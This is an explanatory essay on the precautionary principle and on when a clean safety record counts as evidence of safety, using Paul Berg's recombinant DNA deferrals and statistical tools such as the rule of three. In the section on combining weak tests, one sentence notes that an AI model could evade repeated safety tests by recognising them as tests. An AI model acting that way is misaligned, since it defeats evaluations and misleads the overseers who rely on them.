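# The precautionary principle and research with no demonstrated harm: who must prove what when evidence of safety is missing

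## What does the precautionary principle say when no harm has been observed?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that either allow or require protective action against a serious possible harm before science has established that the harm is real. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) traces the idea back at least to German environmental legislation of the 1970s, and it is now part of climate and biodiversity treaties and European Union law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of the delay the principle is meant to prevent. Regulators disregarded the danger while there was no proof of a link with lung disease, and by the time proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

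It is harder to decide what to do about an activity with no victims than about asbestos, whose victims could be counted. Suppose a laboratory plans an experiment of a kind that has never hurt anyone, but hardly anyone has checked whether it could. May the laboratory go ahead, and who must find out whether the experiment is safe? The biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues faced these questions in the 1970s, when they put off some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms). Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, face similar questions now.

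People debating such cases often confuse three statements. "Nobody has shown harm" means that no case has come to light so far. "Somebody has shown that there is no harm" is a stronger claim, because it needs evidence of safety, meaning findings that would be unlikely if the activity were dangerous. "Nobody has looked" means only that no one has checked, so the activity could be harmless or lethal. A laboratory that has run an experiment fifty times without ever examining its staff can truthfully report that nobody has shown harm, but not that the experiment is harmless. Because the phrase "no evidence of harm" fits all three situations, it does little to settle whether an activity is safe.

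### Rio, Wingspread and the European Commission

The most quoted wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). In it, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, they may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A minister who refuses to restrict an experiment that threatens such damage breaks this rule if the reason is unsettled science, but not if the reason is that the restriction would cost too much. Turner and Hartzell (2004) go further in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, arguing that a person who takes no precautions at all conforms perfectly to this wording, so long as they never plead scientific uncertainty. Principle 15 contains nothing on the burden of proof.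 It also covers only the environment, so its wording would not cover a danger confined to laboratory staff.

In January 1998, 32 treaty negotiators, activists, scholars and scientists met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, and agreed on a much more demanding version of the principle. Their statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They did not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. They added that the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

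This is a real change for the laboratory, which now has to make the case for going ahead. The participants did not specify how strong that case must be. Critics have taken them to demand absolute certainty of safety, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a common misconception. On its reading, the proponent has to prove safety up to some threshold, just as opponents previously had to prove harm. Turner and Hartzell object instead that the statement's central sentence leaves open who must take the precautionary measures and who must pay for them, since even abstaining from an activity costs somebody something.

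The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets preconditions for using the principle. The Commission, the European Union's executive, set them because a treaty prescribed the principle for environmental policy without defining it, and because it worried that governments would use precaution as disguised protectionism. Someone must have identified potentially dangerous effects, and a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, must have failed to determine the risk with sufficient certainty. The Commission considers the choice of response political. Decision-makers may impose a ban, issue a recommendation, fund research or warn the public, and "the decision to do nothing may be a response in its own right". Any measure must be proportionate and consistent with measures in similar fields. Decision-makers must also compare the costs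 and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and revise the measure as the science develops.

The Commission's answer on who bears the burden of proof depends on whether a product needs approval before sale. Drugs, pesticides and food additives do, and the law treats them as hazardous until the company has done the scientific work to show otherwise. The company carries two separate burdens, because it must produce the evidence and it also loses if the evidence stays inconclusive. For products that do not need approval, users, consumer associations or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. Decision-makers may move that burden to the producer in a particular case, but the Commission refused to make this a general rule. Its reading seems to be the common one, since most experts agree, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015), that the principle does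 not in itself call for bans or for a reversed burden of proof.

### A harm, a level of knowledge and a remedy

These texts differ a good deal, but philosophers have found the same structure in all of them. Turner and Hartzell report that Neil Manson proposed in 2002 that every formulation has a damage condition (which harmful effect is in question), a knowledge condition (how much anyone must know about the causal link) and a remedy. Per Sandin's similar analysis from 1999 separates the action itself from whether it is mandatory or merely permitted.

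The precautionary principle has a weak and a strong version. The weak version holds that lack of certainty is no excuse for inaction, and Principle 15 is the standard example. The strong version holds that nobody may begin an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. A clear example is the UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature of 1982, which declared that activities should not proceed where their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. Commentators usually call the Wingspread statement strong too, and its burden of proof fits that label, but its remedy is less strict. Turner and Hartzell point out that a "precautionary measure" can mean abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting its extent or arranging in advance to repair it. A laboratory that worked behind good barriers might well comply without stopping its research.

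Sandin and colleagues dislike the words "weak" and "strong" because they suggest a difference of degree, when in their view the difference is one of kind. A rule like Principle 15 restricts which arguments people may use in a debate. In essence, it bars the argument from ignorance ("we do not know that it is harmful, so we need not act"). A rule like the Wingspread one prescribes what people must do. Sandin and colleagues seem right, because a ban on a bad argument, however strict, does not amount to an instruction to stop an experiment.

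The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the economist Alan Randall's general formula for the principle, which leaves E, T and R to be specified: given evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T, society should invoke a remedy more potent than R. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that the evidence, threat and remedy must fit one another. He first chooses a safety target, then finds the least demanding knowledge condition that still yields consistent advice, and prefers the cheapest of the precautions that pass. So a worse possible harm can justify action on weaker evidence, and a mild remedy, such as a register of experiments, needs less evidence than a ban.

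If nobody has looked for a hazard, most forms of the precautionary principle do not yet apply. Sandin and colleagues could find no authoritative formulation that requires precautions without particular evidence, scientific or other, of a possible hazard. That evidence need not include observed harm. David Resnik requires only that a threat be plausible, and he counts analogy, precedent and coherence with existing knowledge towards plausibility. For example, a biologist can offer some support of this kind by describing how a modified organism might spread, before anyone has fallen ill.

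Turner and Hartzell call the trade-off in setting the knowledge condition the threshold problem. If the condition is too low, almost any activity meets it, but if it is too high, the principle doesn't apply in the cases that led people to want it, where the research is missing. The European Commission eases the problem by making a scientific evaluation the starting point. For an unexamined experiment, then, the precautionary response may begin with simply asking someone competent to examine it.

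### Risk, uncertainty and two ways of being wrong

Decision theorists use the word "risk" only when a decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and can assign them probabilities. Under "uncertainty", the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes but has no well-founded probabilities for them. Under "ignorance", the list of possible outcomes is itself incomplete.

The distinction matters because the usual method for handling risk requires a probability. The expected loss from an accident is its probability multiplied by its cost, *p* × *L*. If an accident that would cost 10 million euros has a probability of one in a thousand, the expected loss is 10,000 euros, and a safety cabinet that removes the danger for 5,000 is worth buying. Now suppose the evidence only supports a probability between one in a billion and one in a hundred. The expected loss is then between one cent and 100,000 euros,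 and the calculation cannot show whether the cabinet is worth buying. An analyst could still pick one number from the range. Stirling (2016), writing about the governance of technology, criticizes what advocates call "science based" assessment for assigning each outcome a single probability and presenting the result as an adequate picture of what nobody knows.

Most real cases don't fit neatly into these categories. People often have a rough idea of how likely an outcome is but too little evidence to assign it a probability. For this reason, Steel argues against equating "scientific uncertainty" in the official texts with "uncertainty" in decision theory.

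A decision about an activity can err by treating a dangerous activity as safe, which is a false negative, or by treating a safe one as dangerous, which is a false positive. The same errors can occur when statisticians test a null hypothesis, the default assumption that one thing has no effect on another. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive, or type I error, and keeping a false one is a false negative, or type II error. For a given amount of data, reducing the risk of one error usually increases the risk of the other.

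Scientists ordinarily guard against false positives because a false finding misleads everyone who builds on it, while a later study can still find a real effect that an earlier one missed. A regulator may not have time to wait for that later study, because people remain exposed in the meantime. Some philosophers therefore read the precautionary principle as a preference for false positives over false negatives in regulation. Toxicologists already apply a similar preference when they take a dose that animals tolerate and divide it, usually by 100, before calling it acceptable for humans.

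John Harris and Søren Holm have objected that giving extra weight to evidence of danger distorts people's beliefs about the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from several authors the reply that regulators should apply this extra weight when they decide what to permit, and scientists should keep it out of their conclusions. The factor of 100 is a rule about what to permit while data are missing, and a toxicologist can apply it without believing that humans are a hundred times more sensitive than rats. This seems a good answer as long as people keep the two jobs separate, which is harder when the same experts do both.

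When nobody has tested whether research is safe, the default rule determines which errors occur. If work may proceed until someone shows harm, any untested work that is dangerous will be allowed, which is a false negative. Requiring someone to show safety first instead produces false positives, because it also holds up untested work that is harmless.

### Research and products on sale

Much of the official wording was written for pollutants and products, and it fits research badly. By the time a company applies to sell a pesticide, the substance has a fixed composition and a known use. The company can feed it to rats and spray it on trial plots, and the regulator can judge the results before the public is exposed to it. An experiment has no finished product to test. Scientists run it because they do not know the result, so neither they nor a regulator can list all its possible consequences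 in advance. The benefits are as hard to state as the dangers, so the comparison of costs and benefits that the European Commission asks for starts with information missing on both sides.

Research also produces the missing data. Taken literally, the strong version of the principle is circular because it forbids experiments until someone shows safety, which requires experiments. Product law allows an exception for testing. As long as the health risk of a substance remains too uncertain, the European Commission writes, the legislator may not authorise its use, "unless exceptionally for test purposes". World trade law requires a country that restricts imports on health grounds with insufficient evidence to seek the missing information and review the restriction within a reasonable time. The Commission adds that tight budgets or other political priorities should not excuse long delays. Under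 Randall's formula, a remedy should both protect people and generate evidence, and the more evidence it is expected to generate, the less is needed before adopting it.

An exemption for tests makes sense when the test is small compared with the harm in question, as when a few hundred rats stand in for millions of consumers. It makes less sense for an organism that can multiply and spread, because the first trial may be enough to cause the full harm. The decision then depends largely on whether a safer experiment could supply the same data, perhaps with a weakened organism or under containment (physical or biological measures that keep an experiment's products from spreading). If so, the laboratory can do that experiment first, and supporters of the weak and strong versions of the principle have little left to disagree about. Otherwise, someone has to decide without the data whether to risk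 allowing harmful research or blocking safe research.

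## What did Paul Berg argue about experiments that had harmed no one?

Berg, who worked at Stanford University, twice argued for caution. In 1971 he postponed an experiment in his own laboratory, and in July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone several more. Nobody was known to have fallen ill from recombinant DNA at either time, and hardly anyone had studied whether it could cause illness.

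### The SV40 experiment

Berg wanted to know whether genes from a bacterium would work inside the cells of a mammal. He chose to carry the genes in with SV40, a monkey virus that researchers had isolated in 1960 and soon found to cause tumours in hamsters. David Jackson, a postdoctoral fellow in his laboratory, began joining SV40's ring of DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome. This plasmid carried three genes from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and that geneticists everywhere used.

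The plasmid could multiply in *E. coli*, so the joined molecule might too, which would let a laboratory grow SV40 genes in bacteria. Accounts differ on whether Berg intended this. In *A Stanford Professor's Career in Biochemistry, Science Politics, and the Biotechnology Industry*, an oral history from 1997, Berg (2000) denied ever planning it, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. But the historian Doogab Yi, who had access to a 1977 interview with Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz, wrote in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) that growing SV40 genes in *E. coli* was Mertz's research project and that Berg had suggested the techniques. Yi's version seems more likely, because Berg told Discover magazine that the experiments aimed to put new genes "into human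 cells and into bacterial cells".

In June 1971 Mertz described her project at a summer course on animal viruses at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. One of the instructors, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and Berg's laboratory was going to put its genes into a bacterium that lives in people. In his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991), a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reports that Pollack also suggested putting the genes into a virus that does not grow in gut bacteria instead.

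Berg at first thought "this was absurd", he recalled in the DNA Learning Center's *Reaction to outrage over recombinant DNA, Paul Berg*. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he knew that countless laboratory workers had handled SV40 without ill effects and that some early batches of polio vaccine had contained it. But he kept talking to Pollack and began to consult others. The Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had been worrying about biological weapons, would not tell him to go ahead, and said that harm was possible and Berg would have to take responsibility for it. Berg also visited virologists at the NIH, in a building dedicated to scientists who had caught fatal diseases through their research. One of them, Andrew Lewis, remembered Berg saying that some of the people he had consulted saw a line that nobody should cross until more was known.

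By the autumn Berg had concluded he could not say with "one hundred percent assurance that this experiment would pose zero risk". He told his co-workers to postpone putting the joined DNA into *E. coli*. They also delayed putting it into mammalian cells, although nobody had seriously objected to that. Mertz decided for herself to drop the project. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes her as not wanting to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people".

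Berg's worry made him hesitate, but Jackson's departure also contributed to the delay. Jackson, who would have done the next step, left early in 1972 for a job at the University of Michigan, and Berg later suspected that he would not have held the work back if Jackson had stayed.

### What the polio vaccine could show

Berg cited the contamination of polio vaccine as one reason to think that work with the monkey virus SV40 was not so dangerous. Vaccine makers had grown poliovirus in monkey kidney cells, many of which carried SV40, and a survey in 1961 and 1962 found that many vaccinated people had antibodies to it. Several million people had received contaminated vaccine, but the available information did not suggest any change in how often they got cancer or which kinds they got.

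Others replied that bacteria would bring SV40 into the body in a new way. Gut bacteria constantly die and release their DNA, so a person carrying the altered *E. coli* might be exposed every day at the intestinal wall. Berg remembered the contaminated vaccine as the Salk vaccine, which is injected and so provides little evidence about that kind of exposure. *Time* magazine referred instead to the oral vaccine. That would be a closer comparison, although swallowing a virus still differs from carrying bacteria that keep copying its genes.

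The laboratory workers' record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because for a long time nobody had tested which of them the virus had infected. When Berg had his own staff tested, almost everyone had antibodies. Yi adds that nobody had reported an illness. This was some evidence of safety, but the staff of one laboratory is a small group, and cancer can take decades to appear.

In January 1973, Berg and Pollack brought about 100 biomedical scientists together at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss such questions. (The better-known conference on recombinant DNA took place there two years later.) The participants reviewed the evidence on known viruses and found none that had demonstrably caused a human cancer. They also had the information about the vaccine recipients. Even so, Fredrickson writes, it was obvious that someone would eventually have to make a fuller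 epidemiological search to be more certain.

The SV40 contamination went back to the late 1950s, so about fifteen years had passed, and many of the recipients had been children. If SV40 caused cancer only after thirty years, nobody would have seen a case yet. A small increase in a rare tumour could also go unnoticed in the overall cancer rate. The participants recommended regularly taking and storing blood samples from laboratory workers, so that if someone later developed cancer, doctors could check what that person had been exposed to.

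In his closing remarks, Berg called for "caution and some serious efforts to define the limits of whatever potential hazards exist". He said that doing less would be playing "Russian roulette" with scientists' own health and with the welfare of people who depended on their judgment. Francis Black of Yale University thought that caution would also harm people, because safety measures would use up grant money and delay the control of cancer. Even if five or ten people were to die, he said, this "might be a small price" for the lives saved. Black's comparison is fair if no more than ten people die, but nobody at the meeting could guarantee that.

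A quarter of a century later, researchers had still not settled whether SV40 causes tumours in humans. In 1997 Berg mentioned a recent NIH conference on the question, held because doctors had found SV40 genes in the tumours of a number of patients. This does not prove that the virus caused the tumours, since it might have infected them after they formed. Berg still maintained that no tumours were known to have come from the vaccine.

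### The letter of July 1974

Berg's restraint reassured other scientists while joining DNA remained difficult, because they thought hardly any other laboratory could do it. This changed in 1972, when Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated the enzyme EcoRI and Mertz found that it leaves DNA with sticky ends that join easily to one another. Within a year, Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used it to combine two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics and put the result into *E. coli*. Scientists who heard about this at a conference in June 1973 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

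By then Berg was getting telephone calls from people who wanted materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment" and had not thought about the danger at all. Many of the newcomers were biochemists who had never learned to handle dangerous microbes. They sucked liquids into glass tubes by mouth and poured leftover *E. coli* down the drain. Berg later emphasized this inexperience when he explained the letter, saying that part of its purpose was to alert people who did not know the most basic safety measures.

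Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974, and four more researchers, Boyer and Cohen among them, added their names to what the group had drafted. *Science* published the letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, on 26 July. The signers asked scientists everywhere to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

- Type 1: making new plasmids that copy themselves and could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where those strains had neither before.
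- Type 2: joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

In later interviews, Berg counted three kinds of experiment. In the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, for instance, he named toxin genes, drug-resistance genes and cancer genes. His count differs from the letter's because Type 1 includes both toxins and resistance. "Cancer genes" also describes Type 2 too narrowly, since that type covers animal viruses whether or not anyone suspects them of causing cancer. Berg also recalled that the letter identified a wide variety of experiments that could proceed without risk, but it contains no such list, and most experiments go unmentioned.

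The signers were less strict about experiments that joined animal DNA to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria. They asked scientists to "carefully weigh" plans for this work, because animal DNA often contains sequences resembling those of tumour viruses, but they did not ask anyone to stop. Boyer, Cohen and John Morrow, a student of Berg's, had already done such an experiment with frog genes in *E. coli*.

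Lewis thought this far too lenient. On 28 June, after hearing a draft read out, he wrote to Berg asking for a halt to all work with recombinants that could multiply in organisms living in humans (National Institutes of Health, 1974). He wanted the halt to last until a broader group, including people with no stake in the research, had judged the risks. Lewis had a point, since a frog gene in *E. coli* also multiplies and nobody could be sure what it would do. The signers' best available answer was that they had a specific reason to fear a toxin or a tumour virus and a much weaker reason to fear a frog gene.

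The deferral was to last until someone had "better evaluated" the hazards or until there were "adequate methods" for preventing the molecules from spreading. Either condition was enough, so a laboratory would not have to show that its bacteria were harmless if it could reliably contain them. The signers set no end date and did not specify how thorough the evaluation had to be. They asked the director of the NIH to set up a committee to evaluate the hazards and write guidelines, and they proposed an international meeting early in 1975. The task of producing evidence therefore fell mainly to a public funder rather than to each scientist who wanted to do an experiment.

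Berg and his colleagues acknowledged that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because there were few experimental data on the hazards. They also acknowledged that scientists who followed their advice would have to postpone, and might have to abandon, some worthwhile experiments.

### The argument, premise by premise

Berg did not present his reasoning as a formal argument. This reconstruction paraphrases the letter and his recollections:

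1. There is a plausible way for the experiment to cause serious harm.
2. There are few data on whether it would.
3. Missing data do not establish safety.
4. The products can replicate and spread beyond the laboratory.
5. Waiting has a cost, but a bounded one.
6. So scientists should defer the experiment until they have evaluated the hazard better or can contain it.

Berg came closest to stating the third premise himself when he told Discover that the group wrote the letter because they "didn't really know if there is any danger".

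Premises 2 and 3 are hard to deny, but alone they show only that nobody has established safety. They are true of almost any new experiment, including a harmless one. Berg's "zero risk" remark also applies too broadly, because no scientist can give complete assurance about any experiment. If that were the whole argument, it would rule out all laboratory work.

A plausible mechanism of harm distinguishes the experiments that call for precaution from the rest. In 1971 the mechanism rested on three known facts: SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, it alters human cells in a dish, and *E. coli* lives in people. The steps from those facts to a case of cancer were guesswork. The altered bacterium would have to establish itself in someone's gut, its DNA would have to survive there after the bacterium died, a cell of the gut wall would have to take up the DNA, and that cell would then have to turn cancerous.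 If each of these four steps had one chance in ten, the probability of the whole sequence would be one in ten thousand. With one chance in a thousand for each step, it would be one in a trillion. Berg thought that DNA would break down easily in the gut, but he had no figures for any of the steps, so neither he nor Pollack could calculate which answer was closer to the truth.

Premise 4 is why such a doubtful mechanism could justify stopping rather than just taking precautions. Berg kept working with SV40, in a laboratory with filtered air, negative pressure and protective hoods, because the people most exposed to it were the ones working there. A gut bacterium carrying its genes might have spread to people who had never heard of the experiment, and nobody could have recalled it. But scientists did not apply this premise consistently. Lewis had studied hybrids of SV40 and adenovirus, a common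 cause of respiratory infections, that could multiply on their own. The NIH responded by having laboratories sign a memorandum of understanding before they received samples, and the research continued.

The argument could support a deferral of unknown length only if the losses from waiting were limited. In 1971, Berg asked himself whether he could answer his scientific question in another way, ideally without creating an organism that could spread. If he could, he would lose some time but not the knowledge. Mertz later studied SV40 by other means. The delay still set back Berg's group, which lost the race to clone genes to Boyer and Cohen, who worked with plasmids instead of tumour viruses. The letter's only guarantee that the losses would stay limited was its plan for a meeting within months. Black's objection is strongest here, since a ten-year delay in cancer research might have killed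 more people than the experiments put at risk.

The argument rests mainly on the mechanism and the possibility of spread. It supports a pause instead of a ban because the burden involved is limited, which is roughly what Steel's matching of the remedy to the evidence and the threat would suggest.

Berg claimed less than people sometimes suggest. He did not say that harm was likely. He did not want all research on recombinant DNA to stop, and told *Discover* that moving *E. coli* genes into *E. coli* was an experiment "you can do in your kitchen sink". He also did not require researchers to prove safety with certainty. His talk of "zero risk" comes close to that, but he was explaining why he hesitated over one experiment. The letter he signed would have let work resume on the basis of good containment alone.

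### "What-ifs are easy to generate"

Later in life Berg sounded much less patient with hypothetical dangers. "What-ifs are easy to generate," he told Discover at 78, adding that any group of reasonably intelligent people could think up all kinds of outcomes. He was talking about public fear of cloning, not his 1971 decision, which he described without regret in the same interview. But Pollack's telephone call had also raised a what-if, and Berg said in the oral history that all the worries people pressed on him at the time were hypothetical.

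Berg had begun to argue this way within two years of the letter. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was considering whether to stop recombinant DNA research at Harvard. In a letter to the mayor and council, he wrote that the extent and certainty of the risks were "largely conjectural", and that the new federal guidelines were stricter than any scientific evidence required (Berg, 1976). He warned them against suppressing research "on the pretext of imagined risk".

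These statements are consistent with the 1974 letter, whose signers had said that nobody had demonstrated the risk. By 1976, guidelines also required secure laboratories and weakened bacteria, so one of the two conditions for ending the deferral had arguably been met. But a council member could have asked Berg why Pollack's conjecture justified a pause while theirs was only a pretext. The best reply is that Pollack had named a particular virus, a particular bacterium and a way for the bacterium to carry the virus into people, and had suggested a safer experiment. Berg did not turn this into a general test for telling serious conjectures from idle ones, so his argument depends on scientists judging plausibility well when they have almost no data.

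## When does the absence of observed harm count as evidence of safety?

The popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which resembles Berg's premise that missing data do not establish safety, is wrong if read literally. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the blog post *The Bayes Who Wasn't There*, explained why. Before anyone looks for harm, the probability that an experiment is dangerous is a weighted average of the probabilities after finding harm and after finding none. If finding harm would raise the probability, finding none must lower it. The drop may be tiny, and its size depends mostly on how likely the observers were to notice harm if it existed.

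### How much a clean record is worth

Let *h* be the probability, before anyone looks, that an experiment is hazardous. Let *d* be the detection power, the probability that a test or a period of observation would reveal the harm if it were real. Assume for now that safe experiments never appear to cause harm. Then a safe experiment always has a clean record, and a hazardous one has a clean record with probability 1 − *d*. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an experiment with a clean record is hazardous:

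*h*(1 − *d*) / [*h*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)]

If 100 of 1,000 proposed experiments are hazardous, *h* is 10%. With a detection power of 5%, observers catch 5 of the hazardous experiments and miss 95. Those 95 are among the 995 experiments with clean records, so a clean record lowers the probability of hazard only from 10% to about 9.5%. With a detection power of 95%, observers miss only 5 hazardous experiments among 905 clean records, and the probability falls to about 0.55%.

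The answer also depends on the starting probability:

| Detection power | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 0.95% | 9.5% | 48.7% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 5.3% | 33.3% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.55% | 4.8% |

A person who initially puts the chance of harm at 50% and then sees a very good test find none is still more worried than a person who starts at 1% and sees no test. So two scientists can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to go ahead with the research.

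Many weak tests can together be as informative as one strong test. If 59 independent tests each have a 5% chance of detecting a harm, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.95^59, or just under 5%, so together they are about as good as one test with a power of 95%. This holds only if the tests miss the harm independently. If all 59 look for fever and the harm is cancer, they will all miss it. Similarly, repeated tests of an AI model could all miss a harmful behavior if the model recognized each one as a test.

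### The argument from ignorance

It is an argument from ignorance to conclude that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. In a safety dispute, a researcher can commit this fallacy by concluding that the work is safe because nobody has shown that it is dangerous, and an opponent can commit it by concluding that the work is dangerous because nobody has shown that it is safe. Neither conclusion follows if neither side has looked for evidence.

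Sometimes worried people go further and treat the absence of observed harm as a sign of danger. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage on the west coast was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He thought the enemy was saving sabotage for a coordinated attack. But sabotage would surely have alarmed him too, and by Yudkowsky's argument, sabotage and its absence cannot both raise the probability of a plot.

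Still, people rely on arguments of this form all the time, often sensibly. Someone who has not felt a porcupine underneath them can conclude that they have not sat on one. The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Arguments from Ignorance*, defended the form as a common and legitimate type of reasoning with its own structure. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, also treats it as a presumptive argument, but considers Walton's elaborations unhelpful. The porcupine inference depends on the unstated premise that the person would know if they had sat on one. In a safety dispute, the corresponding premise is that someone looked for the harm and would probably have found it if it existed.

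A search for the virus XMRV met this condition well. Some researchers had linked the virus to prostate cancer and chronic fatigue syndrome. Another team then tested samples from patients and healthy people without knowing which were which. They found no XMRV, and gave their paper a title beginning "Absence of evidence". A retrovirus specialist thought this was too modest, and wrote in *A cautionary tale of virus and disease* that they had found "firm evidence of absence".

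Medical researchers more often make the opposite mistake of treating a failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and injections that close the vein. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. If one treatment had been better by the margin they considered worthwhile, the trial would have had only a 5% chance of a statistically significant result. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

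This trial was even less informative than the 5% case in the table, which assumed no false alarms. At the conventional threshold, about 5% of trials comparing two equally good treatments produce a significant result by chance. So this trial was about as likely to come out "not significant" whether or not the treatments differed by that margin, and its result was almost no evidence either way. Likewise, the absence of observed harm is evidence that an activity is safe only if a dangerous activity would appear to cause harm more often than a safe one.

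Trials too small to detect a real effect were common. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 apparently negative trials, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. They also report that only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant benefit, but the combined data showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to appreciate this because most of the individual trials had seemed to fail.

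In 1995, Altman and Bland asked whether absence of evidence is a good enough reason to do nothing about a suspected danger to public health. Their examples included "mad cow disease" spreading to people and antimony in cot mattresses causing sudden infant deaths. At the time, an official could have said "there is no clear evidence" about either one. Seven months later, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. An expert inquiry eventually found nothing to support the mattress theory.

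Statisticians have methods for supporting a claim of no effect. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends equivalence tests, among others. The researcher sets the smallest effect that would matter, then checks whether the data rule out effects that large or larger. A Bayes factor instead compares how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* reports Bayes factors for 43 null results from a leading medical journal. The evidence for no effect was strong on average, but it varied a great deal and was generally stronger in larger studies.

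### The rule of three

For a series of trials without a single accident, there is a simple way to work out how large the risk could still be. Suppose every trial has the same probability *p* of causing harm, the trials are independent, and someone would notice every case. The probability that *n* trials in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that would still produce such a run 5% of the time, set

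(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If the true rate were higher than this, a run with no observed harm would happen less than 5% of the time. That is not the same as a 95% probability that the true rate is lower.

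Three hundred trials with no observed harm are compatible with a harm rate as high as 1%. If a million people then used the product, that rate would mean 10,000 cases of harm. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would require about three million trials with no observed harm.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths from new keyhole operations. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors and sees no cardiac arrests among the first 100. By the rule of three, the risk could still be 3%.

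Observers often miss some cases of harm. If they would notice only one case in ten, the rule limits the rate of *noticed* harm, and the bound on actual harm is ten times higher. Three hundred trials with no observed harm would then be compatible with an actual harm rate of 10%. For this reason, when a drug is reported to have had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

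Background illness causes the opposite difficulty. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes the plan for a study of an inhaled painkiller. The researchers calculated that if none of 1,250 patients developed liver problems, the rate could be put below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected background illness to cause a few cases, which made a count of zero unlikely, so they added comparison groups of patients who had not taken the drug.

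People sometimes mistake the upper bound for an estimate of the risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's rate. But a group of 167 patients on the old agent would also have had no serious reactions about 78% of the time, so the new agent's record gives little reason to think it either better or worse.

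Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from what radiologists already know. They assume that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one and almost certainly less than five times as risky. After 167 patients with no observed harm, this gives an estimated risk of 0.022%, with a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.11%. These figures are much more useful to a doctor than an upper limit of 1.8%, but they depend on the old agent being a good guide to the new one. They found that without such a guide, starting assumptions that statisticians commonly treat as neutral give upper limits from almost zero to 1.8%. Biologists in 1974 had no older version of recombinant DNA to compare with.

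Using the upper bound is not always cautious either, because it can make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The highest false-positive rate allowed by the rule of three gave a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder, while the best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%, about three times as high.

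### Harm that comes late, rarely or without witnesses

Adding more people to a study does not help if the harm takes longer to appear than the study lasts, which was one weakness of the SV40 vaccine record. Suppose an exposure, if harmful, has a 50% chance of showing its effects within ten years and otherwise shows them later. Ten years of perfect monitoring would then have a 50% chance of detecting the harm, and finding none would lower a 10% probability of hazard only to 5.3%. Monitoring ten million people instead of ten thousand would not lower it further, so researchers would have to wait longer or find an early sign of the disease.

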